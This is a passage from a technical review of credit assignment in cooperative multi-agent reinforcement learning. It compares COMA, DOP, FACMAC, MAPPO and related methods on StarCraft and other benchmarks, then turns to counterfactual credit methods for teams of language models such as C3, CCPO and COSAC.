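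Chen and colleagues tested COMA, DOP, FACMAC and FOP on a small matrix game that pays 15 if both agents choose A, −12 if only one does, and 10 if neither does. They reported the worst of five runs for each method, and all four ended with a payoff of 10. COMA failed even though its critic estimated the value of the best joint action at 14.9, close to the true 15. DOP's critic estimated it at −32.5.

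Polarisation was the only method to find the payoff of 15. However, each of its two policies gave A a probability of only about 0.4, compared with 0.3 for each of the other two actions, so the team gets 15 only if both agents take their most likely action. Agents that sampled from those policies would average close to zero.

The polarised method outperformed COMA, MADDPG, DOP, FOP and FACMAC on eight SMAC maps, and it did worse without the exponential. This suggests that the exponential also helps on larger tasks, although StarCraft win rates can't establish whether it helps by escaping a misleading average.

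### FACMAC, FOP and decomposed soft actor-critic

A critic that represents interactions between agents avoids DOP's poor value estimates. In QMIX, the agents' values must combine monotonically because each agent chooses the action with its own highest value. An actor-critic method has separate policies, so its critic can take any form. Peng and colleagues use this freedom in FACMAC, which mixes the agents' values with either a monotonic network like QMIX's or an unrestricted one.

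FACMAC trains deterministic policies by following the critic's gradient with respect to the agents' actions. For discrete actions, it uses a smooth approximation to sampling so that the gradient can pass through the choice. Its critic and actors both learn from a replay buffer, but unlike MADDPG, it recomputes every agent's action from the current policies when it updates the actors.

Peng and colleagues describe this as optimising over the whole joint action, and they illustrate it with a point where each agent's own gradient is zero but the joint gradient is not. That can't happen with a differentiable critic, because the joint gradient is just the agents' own gradients listed together. The benefit more likely comes from the critic now scoring actions the team would really take. This addresses the part of the mismatch caused by partners' outdated actions, as redrawing the actions also did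 for MAAC.

FACMAC beat DOP on all six SMAC maps that Peng and colleagues tried, as well as COMA, and it did better than QMIX on four of them. The two methods differ in too many ways for this to be a verdict on additive critics. The more useful comparisons change one part of FACMAC:

- **Any decomposition or none.** With MADDPG's gradient in both cases, the decomposed critic did much better on the two SMAC maps tested. On the harder one, MMM2, the undecomposed critic learned nothing useful with either gradient.
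- **Plain sum or monotonic network.** The sum scaled better in a chasing game as the number of agents grew. It did drastically worse on a simulated humanoid and on a ten-agent swimming robot, and it was less stable on SMAC, even with a state-dependent offset like DOP's.
- **Monotonic or unrestricted network.** The unrestricted critic solved two games with strong interactions in which both MADDPG and the monotonic version failed. On the harder SMAC maps it was significantly worse.

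A decomposed critic therefore seems to help mainly because it is easier to learn, and how flexible the critic should be depends on the task. This would also explain DOP's lead over COMA more simply than mismatch does.

*FOP* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2021) decomposes the policy instead of the critic. It adds a reward for randomness, as soft actor-critic does, and factorises the optimal joint policy for that objective into individual policies. Zhang and colleagues prove that these converge to the global optimum, provided that the optimal joint policy is a product of individual ones. In a one-step game, the optimal joint policy plays each joint action with probability proportional to $\exp(R(a)/\alpha)$, where $\alpha$ is the strength of the randomness reward. This is a product exactly when the team reward is a sum over agents. The rewards in the climbing game and in Chen and colleagues' matrix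 game are not such sums, so the proof covers neither game, and FOP's failure in the matrix game does not contradict it.

*Decomposed Soft Actor Critic Method for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Pu, Wang and colleagues, 2021) keeps DOP's additive critic but rewards randomness in the policies and, unlike DOP, trains the actors on a buffer of 5,000 episodes. The method takes only the situations from the buffer and averages over the actions that the current policies might choose there. Because the critic is additive, each agent can compute its average exactly.

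Their method did about as well as COMA on maps where all the units are alike and clearly better on the others. It was generally competitive with QMIX and beat it on maps where agents had many actions to choose from, such as one with 64 enemies and 70 possible actions per agent.

Pu and colleagues also tried adding a counterfactual advantage. It made little difference on easier maps but a larger one on a map where three ranged units face five melee units, and they suggest that credit assignment matters more on hard tasks. That reading has little mathematical support, because an exact average over an agent's actions has no sampling noise for a baseline to remove, and the additive critic already removes the other agents' contributions. The two versions also weight the entropy bonus differently, and some runs on that map reached a 90% win rate while others never won.

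## How the methods compare in later tests

COMA has done much worse in later tests than in its inventors' experiments. DOP and MAAC have had few outside tests, nearly all by the inventors of rival methods.

### COMA on the StarCraft benchmark

Samvelyan, Rashid and colleagues (2019) introduced the SMAC benchmark in *The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* and tested COMA on it. The test was not quite independent, since four of COMA's five inventors co-wrote the paper. The team trained each method five times on 14 maps. COMA's median win rate was 98% on a map with two agents, 64% on one with 24, 43% and 31% on two others, and 7% or less on the remaining ten.

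COMA won an average of 17.5% of battles across all the maps, and QMIX won 65%. A simple script that sends the whole team after the nearest enemy won 19%. Independent Q-learning won 31%, although each of its agents learns only the values of its own actions and treats its partners as part of the environment. It beat COMA on eight maps and lost to it on one, and neither method won any battles on the other five. Independent Q-learning does no credit assignment, so the difficulty of credit assignment can't be the whole explanation for COMA's poor results on this benchmark.

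Samvelyan and colleagues attribute the gap to data reuse. Their COMA agents played eight episodes, updated their policies once on those episodes and then discarded them. The value-based methods updated after every episode, each time on 32 episodes from a buffer of 5,000. For every eight episodes played, COMA therefore trained on only those eight, while the value-based methods trained on 256 sampled from the buffer.

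Settings also affect the results a great deal. On the map 3s5z, where each side has three stalkers and five zealots, COMA won 1% of battles in this test and 3% in Li and colleagues' test of their Shapley method. Papoudakis, Schäfer and colleagues (2020) reported 81% in *Benchmarking Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Cooperative Tasks*. That figure is a maximum win rate, and the lengths of training differed, but these differences hardly seem enough to explain the gap. Zhao and Xie later moved the COMA code from Papoudakis and colleagues' published library into another training framework and got 0.5% on the same map.

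### Multi-agent PPO

The strongest challenge to the counterfactual baseline comes from multi-agent PPO (MAPPO), which does not use one. Chao Yu and colleagues describe the method in *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative, Multi-Agent Games* (2022). MAPPO's critic learns only the value of the state, and every agent receives the same advantage regardless of how much it contributed.

Zhao and Xie put COMA, MAPPO and several other methods into one framework, intending to change only the advantage formula. They trained each method five times per task, for eight million steps on SMAC and ten million on SMACv2. COMA won at most 7% of battles on any of the eleven tasks, while MAPPO won between 40% and 99.5%. With 25 marines on each side, MAPPO won almost every battle and COMA won none. The two critics were about the same size, with 175,000 parameters for COMA and 166,000 for MAPPO.

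MAPPO is also ahead early in training. *Scalable Multi-Agent Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports win rates on 15 SMAC maps after only 100,000 or 200,000 steps, with three runs per map. MAPPO beat COMA on nine maps, COMA led by one percentage point on another, and neither won any games on the other five. MAPPO also beat QMIX on six maps and lost to it on three, so a method without a replay buffer can learn quickly from little data.

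### The 2025 benchmark

Papadopoulos, Kontogiannis and colleagues (2025), in *An Extended Benchmarking of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Complex Fully Cooperative Tasks*, suspected that researchers had been fitting their methods to StarCraft and simulated football. They ran eleven algorithms on tasks with no opposing team:

- **Foraging:** agents search a grid for food and must collect it together.
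- **Warehouse:** robots fetch shelves and return them.
- **Spread:** agents cover a set of landmarks without colliding.
- **Image games:** agents play three games from screen images.
- **Overcooked:** two cooks make and deliver soup.
- **Pressure Plate:** agents stand on plates to open doors for one another.

They trained each algorithm five times per task and scored the best policy from late in training. They kept a standard library's default settings for COMA, MAPPO and QMIX, with little tuning. They also ran MAA2C, a plain actor-critic method. Like MAPPO, it gives all agents a shared advantage, but it uses each batch of data only once and does not clip its updates.

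The table averages the scores over each group of tasks. Percentages are win rates, and the other figures are normalised returns, which are comparable only within a row.

| Test | COMA | MAPPO | MAA2C | QMIX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Samvelyan and colleagues, 14 SMAC maps | 17.5% | not run | not run | 65% |
| *Scalable Multi-Agent Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, 15 SMAC maps, little data | 10% | 29% | not run | 18% |
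| Zhao and Xie, 5 SMAC maps | 1% | 91% | not run | not run |
| Zhao and Xie, 6 SMACv2 tasks | 3% | 47% | not run | not run |
| Papadopoulos and colleagues, foraging | 0.02 | 0.46 | 0.64 | 0.29 |
| The same, warehouse | 0.00 | 0.29 | 0.13 | 0.00 |
| The same, Spread | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| The same, image games | 0.23 | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.40 |
| The same, Overcooked | 0.00 | 0.19 | 0.53 | 0.21 |
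| The same, Pressure Plate | 0.32 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.86 |

COMA kept up with the other methods only on Spread and on two tasks that no method handled well: a maze among the image games and one of the three Overcooked kitchens. MASER, a method built for better exploration, also collapsed outside StarCraft, scoring 0.01 on foraging and 0.00 on Overcooked.

Every method in these comparisons gets the same number of environment steps, which favours methods that reuse data. A foraging run took about one hour with COMA and eight with QMIX, so COMA could have played far more episodes in the same time. But MAA2C was as fast as COMA and scored much higher.

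None of the tests in the table included DOP or MAAC. Peng et al. and Chen et al. both compared DOP with their own methods and reported that DOP performed worse. Zhao and Xie tested PPO-Sum, a method related to DOP that has an additive critic but is trained with PPO.

### Why COMA scores so low

Lack of data reuse partly explains COMA's weak results. Vasilev and colleagues more than tripled its average win rate by training on recent episodes several times and updating the critic on whole batches. But MAA2C doesn't reuse its data either, and it scored 0.64 on foraging to COMA's 0.02, so something else must explain the gap between those two.

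COMA fails even with two agents, so the number of joint actions does not fully explain its poor results. A critic that takes joint actions as input has more to learn as the team grows, but two agents with six actions each have only 36 joint actions. On the two-agent foraging task, Papadopoulos and colleagues report 0.03 for COMA and 0.81 for MAA2C. In the smallest Overcooked kitchen, where a soup earns 20 points, COMA averaged 0.2 points per episode, or one soup in a hundred episodes, while MAA2C averaged 287 points, or about 14 soups per episode.

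Chen and colleagues attribute the poor results of methods that calculate each agent's credit explicitly, such as COMA, to centralised-decentralised mismatch. Zhao and Xie mention a similar suggestion, that COMA suffers from relative overgeneralisation, the tendency to prefer actions that are safe with any partner. Both problems are real, but neither can explain why COMA performs worse than MAA2C. A baseline does not change the expected gradient, so with accurate critics the two methods have the same tendency to prefer safe actions.

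Weak exploration may better explain COMA's low scores. In the 2025 benchmark, COMA's bonus for randomness was 0.001, while MAA2C and MAPPO had 0.01. A smaller bonus lets policies settle sooner, perhaps before the agents have found a reward. This could have hurt COMA badly in Overcooked, where agents receive no reward until they deliver a soup. The explanation is less convincing for Pressure Plate, where each agent's reward at every step depends on its distance from its plate. COMA scored about −4,400 there with four agents, against −280 for MAA2C. COMA also had a lower learning rate and used longer returns, so the benchmark can't isolate the bonus's effect.

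My reading of the evidence would put most weight on the critic, for a reason that the two-agent game makes clear.

Suppose a critic has learned the game's average reward, 5.5, but still predicts that value for every joint action. COMA subtracts 5.5 from 5.5, so every advantage is zero and agent 1 learns nothing. A method with a state-value baseline subtracts 5.5 from the reward the team received, and its gradient samples already average to the true gradient of 0.75. If COMA's critic ranks agent 1's actions in the wrong order, the gradient points the wrong way, whereas an error in the state value would only add noise. In longer tasks, errors in later state values cause bias, but the observed rewards still enter the gradient estimate directly.

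PPO-Sum offers some support for this explanation. With an additive critic, the aristocrat utility (AU) reduces to an agent's own value minus its average, which is the advantage PPO-Sum uses. PPO-Sum is therefore close to COMA with a simpler critic. On four SMAC maps where COMA won 0% to 3% of battles, PPO-Sum won 66% to 69%, and on SMACv2 it averaged 32% against COMA's 3%. The counterfactual comparison can evidently work when the critic is easier to learn. PPO-Sum still did worse than MAPPO on all ten of these tasks. Nobody measured the critics' errors in these runs, so the explanation remains an inference.

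### COMA, MAAC and DOP in one framework

Su and Lu modified all three methods in the same way and compared each with its original, using five runs. They replaced the team reward with

$$R(s,a)-\omega\sum_i\log\frac{\pi_i(a_i\mid s)}{\rho_i(a_i\mid s)},$$

where $\rho_i$ is a slowly updated copy of agent $i$'s policy and $\omega$ sets the strength of the penalty. An action that has recently become less likely earns a bonus, and one that has become more likely pays a penalty. This slows down changes to the policy and keeps the agents trying actions they were about to abandon. The counterfactual baseline is useful here for a second reason. The penalty is a sum over agents, so averaging over agent $i$'s own actions cancels the partners' terms, and each agent needs only its own ratio.

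The first test used a randomly generated game with 30 states and three agents with five actions each, which makes 3,750 combinations of state and joint action. The modified COMA tried more of these combinations than the original and earned more reward. With $\omega$ at 10 or 100, however, the agents explored widely but earned little because the penalty far outweighed the reward.

On five SMAC maps, the modified COMA usually finished with a higher win rate than the original, which sometimes learned faster at first and then stopped improving. This fits the view that COMA explores too little, but the modified version also learns from a replay buffer, so the gain could come from either change. On 3s5z and the harder map MMM2, both versions hardly ever won.

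MAAC already learned from a replay buffer, and Su and Lu did not change its network architecture, so its improvement on all five maps probably came from the penalty. The modified DOP also finished ahead of the original in the random game and learned faster on most SMAC maps, but Su and Lu had replaced its tree backup with another way of computing targets, which may also have contributed. They plotted each method's learning curves beside those of its modified version, which helps little in ranking COMA, MAAC and DOP against one another.

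### Why a shared advantage can be enough

MAPPO's success with 25 marines seems surprising, because in theory the noise from a shared advantage can grow with every added agent. MAPPO probably succeeds in part because agents in these benchmarks usually share a single policy network.

Suppose 101 agents each toss a coin, and each head adds 4 to the team reward. If every agent has its own parameter and learns from the team reward minus its average, the standard deviation of an agent's gradient sample is ten times its mean. If all 101 agents share one parameter, the learner adds up their samples, and the ratio falls to 1.4. It stays close to 1.4 however many agents are added. When heads outnumber tails, the reward is above average and the summed score points towards heads. When tails outnumber heads, both signs flip, so the update still makes heads more likely, even though the learner doesn't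 know which agent did what.

The AU would remove all the noise in this example, but there is much less left to remove. The argument depends on the agents being alike. If half of them should play 1 and the other half 0, one shared parameter can't express the right policy, and a network that distinguishes the two groups has to learn each group's behaviour amid the other's noise. MAPPO's results therefore show that many benchmark teams can learn without individual credit, but they are weaker evidence about teams whose members have different jobs.

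### Has anyone changed only the baseline, or only the team size?

The closest recent test of the baseline alone is the ablation by Zhao and Xie, in which their critic won 79% of battles on one map with the whole-team baseline and 0.9% with COMA's individual one. The design of that critic makes the result hard to trust as a verdict on the baseline. If the code follows the published formula, its linear last layer gives an estimated value of the form

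$$\hat Q(s,a)=f(s)+\sum_i w_i(a_i).$$

The difference in estimated value between two of an agent's actions is then the same in every state. Subtracting the individual baseline leaves $w_i(a_i)$ minus its average, and this term would push the agent towards the same action whether an enemy is in front of it or behind it.

Subtracting the state value from this $\hat Q$ would also give an advantage that doesn't depend on the state, yet the state-value variant won most of its battles. It presumably used observed rewards through generalised advantage estimation (GAE), which the paper lists among its common settings without explaining how each variant uses it. If the individual variant didn't use observed rewards in the same way, the ablation changed more than the baseline. Ordinary COMA, which had a different critic, also failed in the same study, so this flaw can't explain all of COMA's poor results.

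The original experiment by Foerster and colleagues is still the more direct comparison. In it, the counterfactual baseline outperformed a learned state value by 4 to 10 percentage points.

No experiment here varies only the number of agents. Zhao and Xie use SMACv2 tasks with five and ten units a side, so the enemy team grows along with the agents' team. MAPPO's win rate fell by 3 to 11 percentage points from the smaller battles to the larger ones. HAPPO, which multiplies together the importance ratios of agents that have already updated, lost 25 to 38 points. COMA's win rate was already too close to zero in the smaller battles for its decline to be informative.

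On Spread, Papadopoulos and colleagues used four, five and eight agents. COMA's losses were 1% smaller than MAA2C's with four agents and 13% smaller with five, but 5% larger with eight. It is hard to tell from these results whether COMA's advantage grows with the team, as it should if the counterfactual baseline mainly removes noise from partners, because the number of landmarks also rose and the agents had separate policies in teams of four and five but a shared policy in the team of eight. The warehouse tasks used the same small layout for two and four robots, and COMA scored 0.02 on both.

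## Estimating the credit without a centralised critic

If COMA's critic is its weak point, a learner can do without it by modelling the team reward directly, rerunning the task with a different action, or fitting a simple formula to each batch of results.

### Learning the reward instead of the value

Training a network to predict the team reward $R(s,a)$ for a single step is easier than training a critic. The network's target is the reward the team has just received, whereas a critic's targets usually include the critic's own estimates of future rewards. The reward for a joint action in a given state also stays the same when the agents' policies change, so old data remain correct training examples. The network still has to extrapolate to joint actions that the team has rarely tried.

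Castellini, Devlin and colleagues (2020), in *Difference Rewards Policy Gradients*, build a method called Dr.Reinforce on the team reward, which they either know or learn with a network. At every step, it calculates each agent's aristocrat utility (AU) from the reward. It then replaces the return in agent $i$'s policy gradient with the discounted sum of those AUs:

$$\Delta G^i_t=\sum_{l\ge 0}\gamma^l\Big[R(s_{t+l},a_{t+l})-\sum_{a_i'}\pi_i(a_i'\mid s_{t+l})\,R(s_{t+l},a_i',a_{-i,t+l})\Big].$$

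This sum can miss an action's effect on later rewards. Suppose an agent first picks one of two rooms. The team then receives a reward of 10 in the first room or 0 in the second, whatever the agent does there. The agent's AU is zero in either room because its actions there make no difference. Its AU for picking the room is also zero because that step has no reward. Dr.Reinforce therefore gives the agent no incentive to prefer the first room.

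The same thing happens in any task with more than one step. The AU averages zero over the agent's own policy in every state, so the later terms in the sum average zero and the expected update follows only the immediate reward. Each subtracted average is a valid baseline for its own step but not for earlier ones, because the agent's earlier actions help determine which states it reaches. In the two rooms, an action can raise an agent's difference return without raising the team's return, contrary to what Castellini and colleagues argue. Tumer and Agogino's per-step rewards avoided this problem by comparing the whole episode with one in which the agent was absent.

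Averaging the team reward is enough when good immediate rewards lead to good returns, or when the task has only one step. In longer tasks, the reward is easier to learn than $Q$ partly because it leaves out the later consequences that $Q$ includes.

Calculating a separate AU for each of thousands of agents is slow, even when the reward is known. Nguyen, Kumar and Lau (2018) adapted difference rewards to large populations, such as taxi fleets, where the reward depends on how many agents do each thing and not on which ones. Agents that take the same action in the same situation then have the same AU, so the learner calculates only one value for each situation and action. One agent's move is also a tiny change in a large population, so the slope of the reward can approximate the difference. The approximation works well even with few agents. On a bar night with six agents and $c=3$, removing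 one agent raises the night's value by 0.132, and the slope gives 0.135.

### Language models that share a reward

Teams of language models are often close to the one-step case. Each agent writes a message, the next agent reads it, and the team receives a single reward for the final answer. If a whole message counts as one action, a run contains only a few actions. But an agent has too many possible messages to list, so the average in the AU has to be estimated from samples.

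The simplest training method does not assign credit to individual agents. MAGRPO, which Shuo Liu and colleagues introduced in 2025, runs the team several times on the same question, subtracts the average reward across the runs from each run's reward, and gives the result to every agent in that run. A poor plan therefore gets a positive score if a later agent makes up for it and the run's reward is above average.

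In *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*, Zhang (2026) examined a curated pool of 84 papers and systems and found only one, C3, that explicitly estimates the counterfactual credit of a single message.

### C3: running the counterfactual

Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Trace Is the State*, designed C3 around the fact that a text-based team can be restarted from an earlier point. The learner keeps a record of everything the agents have written. To estimate a message's value, it restarts the team just before that message, has the same agent write several alternatives, and lets the later agents continue from each one to the final reward.

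The rerun is exact if the record contains everything that affects what happens next. Let $\tau$ be the record so far, $S$ the complete state of the system and $Y$ the later messages. The condition is

$$P\big(Y,R\mid do(a),\tau\big)=P\big(Y,R\mid do(a),S\big)$$

for every message $a$ that the learner might insert, where $do(a)$ means that it puts $a$ in place of the original. A chain of models that read only the question and one another's messages satisfies this. A team that uses tools does so if the record includes the tools' outputs, any stored memory and the decisions about who acts next. Random components may also be drawn afresh, which adds noise but no bias. If an agent has changed an outside database that the learner cannot restore, the guarantee fails.

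With $k$ alternatives and $c$ continuations of each, let $\hat Q_j$ be the average reward that followed alternative $j$. Its credit is

$$\hat A_j=\hat Q_j-\frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{l\neq j}\hat Q_l .$$

The baseline is the average reward of the other alternatives, hence the name leave-one-out. Because the agent draws each alternative independently from the same policy, this average is an unbiased estimate of the expected reward at that point, whatever message $j$ is. It is therefore a sampled version of the average in the AU, except that the later agents are free to respond. Including alternative $j$ in its own baseline would multiply every credit by $(k-1)/k$, or one half when there are two alternatives.

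For example, suppose a planning agent writes two plans and a second agent writes four answers to each. Three of the answers to the first plan are right, and one of the answers to the second is right. The plans receive credits of +0.5 and −0.5 respectively. The one right answer to the second plan receives +1, because the other three answers to that plan were wrong, while each right answer to the first plan receives only +⅓.

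### How noisy the reruns are

Once the alternatives are fixed, the only noise comes from the continuations. If each continuation's reward has variance $\sigma^2$, the credit has variance

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{c}+\frac{\sigma^2}{(k-1)c}=\frac{\sigma^2k}{c(k-1)}.$$

The first term is the noise in the alternative's average, and the second is the noise in the baseline. With two plans, four continuations each and an even chance of success, the standard deviation is 0.35. Chen and colleagues checked the formula on six workflows with 2 to 10 messages and found that the measured variance was between 0.90 and 1.07 times the predicted variance.

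Longer chains can be harder to train, even though the number of agents does not appear in the formula. The researchers split each message's continuations into two halves and measured how well the halves agreed on the ranking of the alternatives. For the first agent in the chain, the rank correlation was 0.64 with two agents, 0.16 with three, 0.15 with five and 0.01 with ten. The noise in the averages only doubled from the shortest chain to the longest, while the variance of the alternatives' true values fell from 0.077 to 0.003. The first agent in the ten-agent chain just restates the problem, so its choice of wording makes little difference, and four continuations are too few to detect it.

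The correlation depends on how much the first message affects the later ones, not only on depth. When two agents alternated for four turns, the correlation was 0.46, much higher than in the three-agent chain.

### C3 against a learned critic

To compare C3 with a critic, Chen and colleagues trained a small text encoder to predict the average reward of each message in the two-agent team, using 400 decision points with four alternative messages each. They then used both methods to rank the alternatives at decision points outside the critic's training data, and compared these rankings with one based on 16 fresh continuations per message.

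C3 had a rank correlation of 0.69 with this reference, and the critic had 0.29. Two separate sets of 16 continuations correlated at only 0.73, so C3 with four continuations was already close to the limit of the test. Retraining the critic on two and four times as much data did not raise its correlation to C3's.

C3 had an advantage because it ran each message it ranked, while the critic predicted from the text alone. This is the usual trade-off with a critic, which needs no new runs to make its predictions. But the team's policy was frozen, which should have made prediction easier than during training. The result supports the suspicion that learned critics rank untaken actions poorly, though only for one small encoder and one task.

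During training, each method received eight rewards per question. C3 used them for two plans with four answers each, while MAGRPO and MAPPO used them for eight independent runs. The table gives percentage scores on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems.

| Method | Messages of up to 512 tokens | Messages of up to 2,048 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | not reported | 88.5 |
| MAPPO | 69.3 | 88.9 |
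| MAGRPO | 74.5 | 89.0 before training collapsed |
| C3 | 82.8 | 89.5 |

Under the shorter limit, C3 beat MAGRPO by 8.28 points, with a 95% interval of 7.48 to 9.08 over five training runs. Its leads of 2.67, 0.26 and 0.09 points on three other mathematics tests were too small to distinguish from chance.

With a limit of 2,048 tokens, the untrained model scored higher than any trained team did with 512. The two settings also differ in training data and in how the models select words, but C3's large lead at the shorter limit may come partly from training the agents to finish within 512 tokens. At the longer limit, C3 led MAGRPO's best checkpoint by only half a point. MAGRPO later became unstable, and its final model scored 1.9%. Each method had only one training run in this setting, so the collapse may not be typical.

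C3 also generated less text. Its tree contains ten messages (two plans and eight answers), while eight separate runs contain sixteen. Under the longer limit, C3 used 37% fewer training tokens than MAPPO.

When an agent chooses from a short list, the learner can try every action and use the AU's average in place of a leave-one-out baseline. *ASCT* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) does this for a single language model that picks the components of a question-answering system, such as its search method. It runs every option to the end, averages the results weighted by the model's probabilities, and subtracts that average from each result. On the HotpotQA test, its best version scored 0.619 on answer quality minus a penalty for computation, compared with 0.594 for VinePPO, which uses reruns only to estimate state values. However, ASCT's reruns use search rules instead of the model's current policy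 to choose later actions, so the values are not exactly the ones a policy gradient needs.

### Deleting an agent measures its presence

*Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* describes CCPO, which removes an agent instead of replacing its message as C3 does. In a team where a Thinker writes the reasoning and a Solver answers, CCPO subtracts the reward the Solver gets when it answers alone.

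Suppose the Solver succeeds 50% of the time on its own, 90% with a good plan and 70% with a poor one, and the Thinker writes good and poor plans equally often.

| Plan | Success rate | Minus the Solver alone | Minus the average over plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.9 | +0.4 | +0.1 |
| Poor | 0.7 | +0.2 | −0.1 |

CCPO's comparison gives the poor plan a positive credit because having any plan is better than having none. Each credit it assigns is the message's own credit plus 0.3, the value of having a Thinker. Taking more samples gives a more accurate estimate of the 0.3 but does not remove it from the credit.

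This baseline is valid because the Solver's solo answer doesn't depend on the plan the Thinker wrote. The extra 0.3 leaves more noise than necessary and makes credits misleading if the learner compares them between agents or questions.

Chen and colleagues measured this effect by deleting the first agent's message at 150 decision points in a three-agent team. At the 52 points where the message strongly influenced the answers and the alternatives differed in value, the deletion changed the success rate by an average of 0.20 in absolute value. The average signed change was only 0.02, because deleting the message helped on some questions and hurt on others.

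The full CCPO procedure mostly cancels its own comparison between the team and the solo answer. For each question, it runs the team four times and pairs each run with a separate solo answer. It subtracts the solo reward from the team's reward, squashes the result so that extreme values count for less, and then subtracts the average over the four runs. This removes anything the four runs have in common, including the value of having a Thinker. Without the squashing, the solo answers would only add random noise to the Thinker's update.

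Removing the Solver would leave no answer, so it has no counterfactual of its own. CCPO gives it a mixture of the joint and solo rewards, weighting the joint reward more heavily when the Thinker has been helping.

With the GRPO optimiser, CCPO beat the shared reward on MATH500 for all four base models, by 1.0 to 2.2 points. Each figure comes from a single run, and a score on 500 questions has a standard error of about two points from question sampling alone. On another test, AMC23, CCPO gained 15 points with one model and lost 12.5 with another. CCPO also needed extra computation for the solo answers. These results do not establish that deleting the Thinker improves training.

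### The aristocrat utility for agents that act in turn

Unlike C3's credit, the original AU holds the other agents' actions fixed, even though later agents in a chain have seen the agent's action and would have reacted to a different one. When agent 2 always played the opposite of agent 1 in the two-agent game, the AU pushed agent 1 the wrong way, with an average gradient of +0.75 instead of −0.5.

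*COSAC* derives the version of the AU that suits this case. Write $a_{<i}$ for the actions before agent $i$'s and $a_{\le i}$ for those up to and including it. Under Wu and colleagues' rule, the baseline $b_i$ may use only the earlier actions. The team reward is first averaged over the later agents' responses, which gives $\mathbb{E}[R\mid a_{\le i}]$. By the same argument that gave the original AU, the baseline that then leaves the smallest mean square is $\mathbb{E}[R\mid a_{<i}]$, the reward the team could expect just before agent $i$ acted. Agent $i$'s credit is the difference:

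$$A_i^{\text{seq}}=\mathbb{E}[R\mid a_{\le i}]-\mathbb{E}[R\mid a_{<i}].$$

In the example, the reward is 4 when agent 1 plays 1 and 6 when it plays 0, and the average is 5, so agent 1's credits are −1 and +1. Multiplying these by the corresponding scores, +0.5 and −0.5, gives a gradient estimate of −0.5 for either action, which is correct and free of noise. Agent 2's credit is always zero because its policy is deterministic.

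Each agent's credit is the change in expected reward from just before it acts to just after. The whole team's credits therefore add up to the expected reward of the joint action minus the team's average. Kuba and colleagues split the variance step by step in the same way, but here the steps follow the order in which the agents actually act.

*COSAC* also proves that $R-b_i$ is factored in Wolpert and Tumer's sense, but that property can be misleading when agents respond to one another. If agent 2's action is held fixed, agent 1 always does better by playing 1, yet it should play 0. The credit correctly favours 0 only because it averages over agent 2's responses.

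### COSAC: a regression in place of reruns

C3 estimates this credit by running the later agents and collecting a real reward each time. COSAC also runs the later agents, but it predicts the reward from a model fitted to the current batch. The model is a sum with one term for each agent, like DOP's critic:

$$\hat f(a)=\sum_i\hat\varphi_i(a_i).$$

Each joint action becomes a row of zeros and ones that marks which action each agent took. With $\Psi$ for the table of all these rows and $r$ for the rewards, ridge regression gives every $\hat\varphi$ in a single calculation:

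$$\hat\varphi=(\Psi^\top\Psi+\lambda I)^{-1}\Psi^\top r .$$

Ridge regression minimises the sum of the squared prediction errors plus $\lambda$ times the sum of the squared coefficients. The penalty pulls the estimates for rarely tried actions towards zero. It also makes the solution unique. Without it, adding a constant to all of one agent's coefficients and subtracting it from all of another's would fit the data equally well, because the predictions would not change.

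If the model goes into the formula for the credit, the earlier agents' terms cancel, since both expectations take their actions as given. Two parts remain:

$$\hat A_i=\underbrace{\hat\varphi_i(a_i)-\mathbb{E}\big[\hat\varphi_i\mid a_{<i}\big]}_{\text{direct effect}}+\underbrace{\sum_{j>i}\Big(\mathbb{E}\big[\hat\varphi_j\mid a_{\le i}\big]-\mathbb{E}\big[\hat\varphi_j\mid a_{<i}\big]\Big)}_{\text{indirect effect}} .$$

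The direct effect is the agent's own contribution minus its average. The indirect effect is the change in the later agents' expected contributions. Suppose that agent 1 adds 2 to the reward by playing 1, agent 2 adds 4 by playing 1, and agent 1 chooses at random. If agent 2 copies agent 1 four times in five, agent 1's credit for playing 1 is +1 directly and +1.2 indirectly. If agent 2 does the opposite four times in five, the indirect effect is −1.2, and the total of −0.2 correctly discourages an action that helps on its own.

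To estimate the indirect effect, COSAC samples $L$ continuations from the later agents' policies and averages the model's predictions. It does this once with agent $i$'s actual action and once with a fresh one. The samples used as agent $i$'s continuations can also serve as the next agent's baseline, which halves the work.

COSAC updates the agents in the order they act. When it updates agent $i$, that agent and the later ones still have the policies that produced the batch, so COSAC doesn't need the cumulative importance ratios that HAPPO uses. The earlier agents' policies have already changed, but the batch contains only actions from their old policies. Agent $i$ therefore learns the right response to each recorded sequence of earlier agents' actions, but the frequencies of those sequences are slightly out of date until the next batch.

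### What the error bounds guarantee

The reward model is wrong wherever agents' contributions interact. Let $\varepsilon(a)=\hat f(a)-R(a)$ be its error, taking $R(a)$ as the mean reward if rewards are noisy. *COSAC* proves that the error in agent $i$'s credit is at most

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{a_i,a_i'}\big|\varepsilon(a_i,a_{-i})-\varepsilon(a_i',a_{-i})\big|\Big]+\max_a|\varepsilon(a)|\cdot D_i .$$

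The first term is small if the model's error is about the same for all of agent $i$'s actions, because a shared error cancels in the comparison between them. In the second term, $D_i$ measures how far agent $i$'s action can shift the later agents' behaviour, and it is zero if they ignore that action. Both terms are zero if the model fits perfectly.

A second theorem bounds the variance. With $m$ agents still to act, $N$ runs in the batch and rewards no larger than $R_{\max}$ in size, the variance is at most

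$$\frac{2(1+m)R_{\max}^2}{\lambda+N\kappa}+\frac{4m^2B^2}{L}.$$

The first term comes from noisy rewards and shrinks as the batch grows, provided that the batch covers the agents' actions well, which $\kappa$ measures. The second term comes from sampling the continuations, and $B$ limits the size of the fitted coefficients. The last agent has no one after it, so its bound doesn't contain the team size explicitly.

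The theorem is more informative about growth than about size. For the first of ten agents, with the settings of the main experiment and the only general value the paper gives for $B$, the second term is about 400 times $R_{\max}^2$, even though no agent's true credit can exceed $2R_{\max}$. The theorem also assumes fresh samples for each comparison, but the algorithm reuses samples.

### COSAC's results in small games

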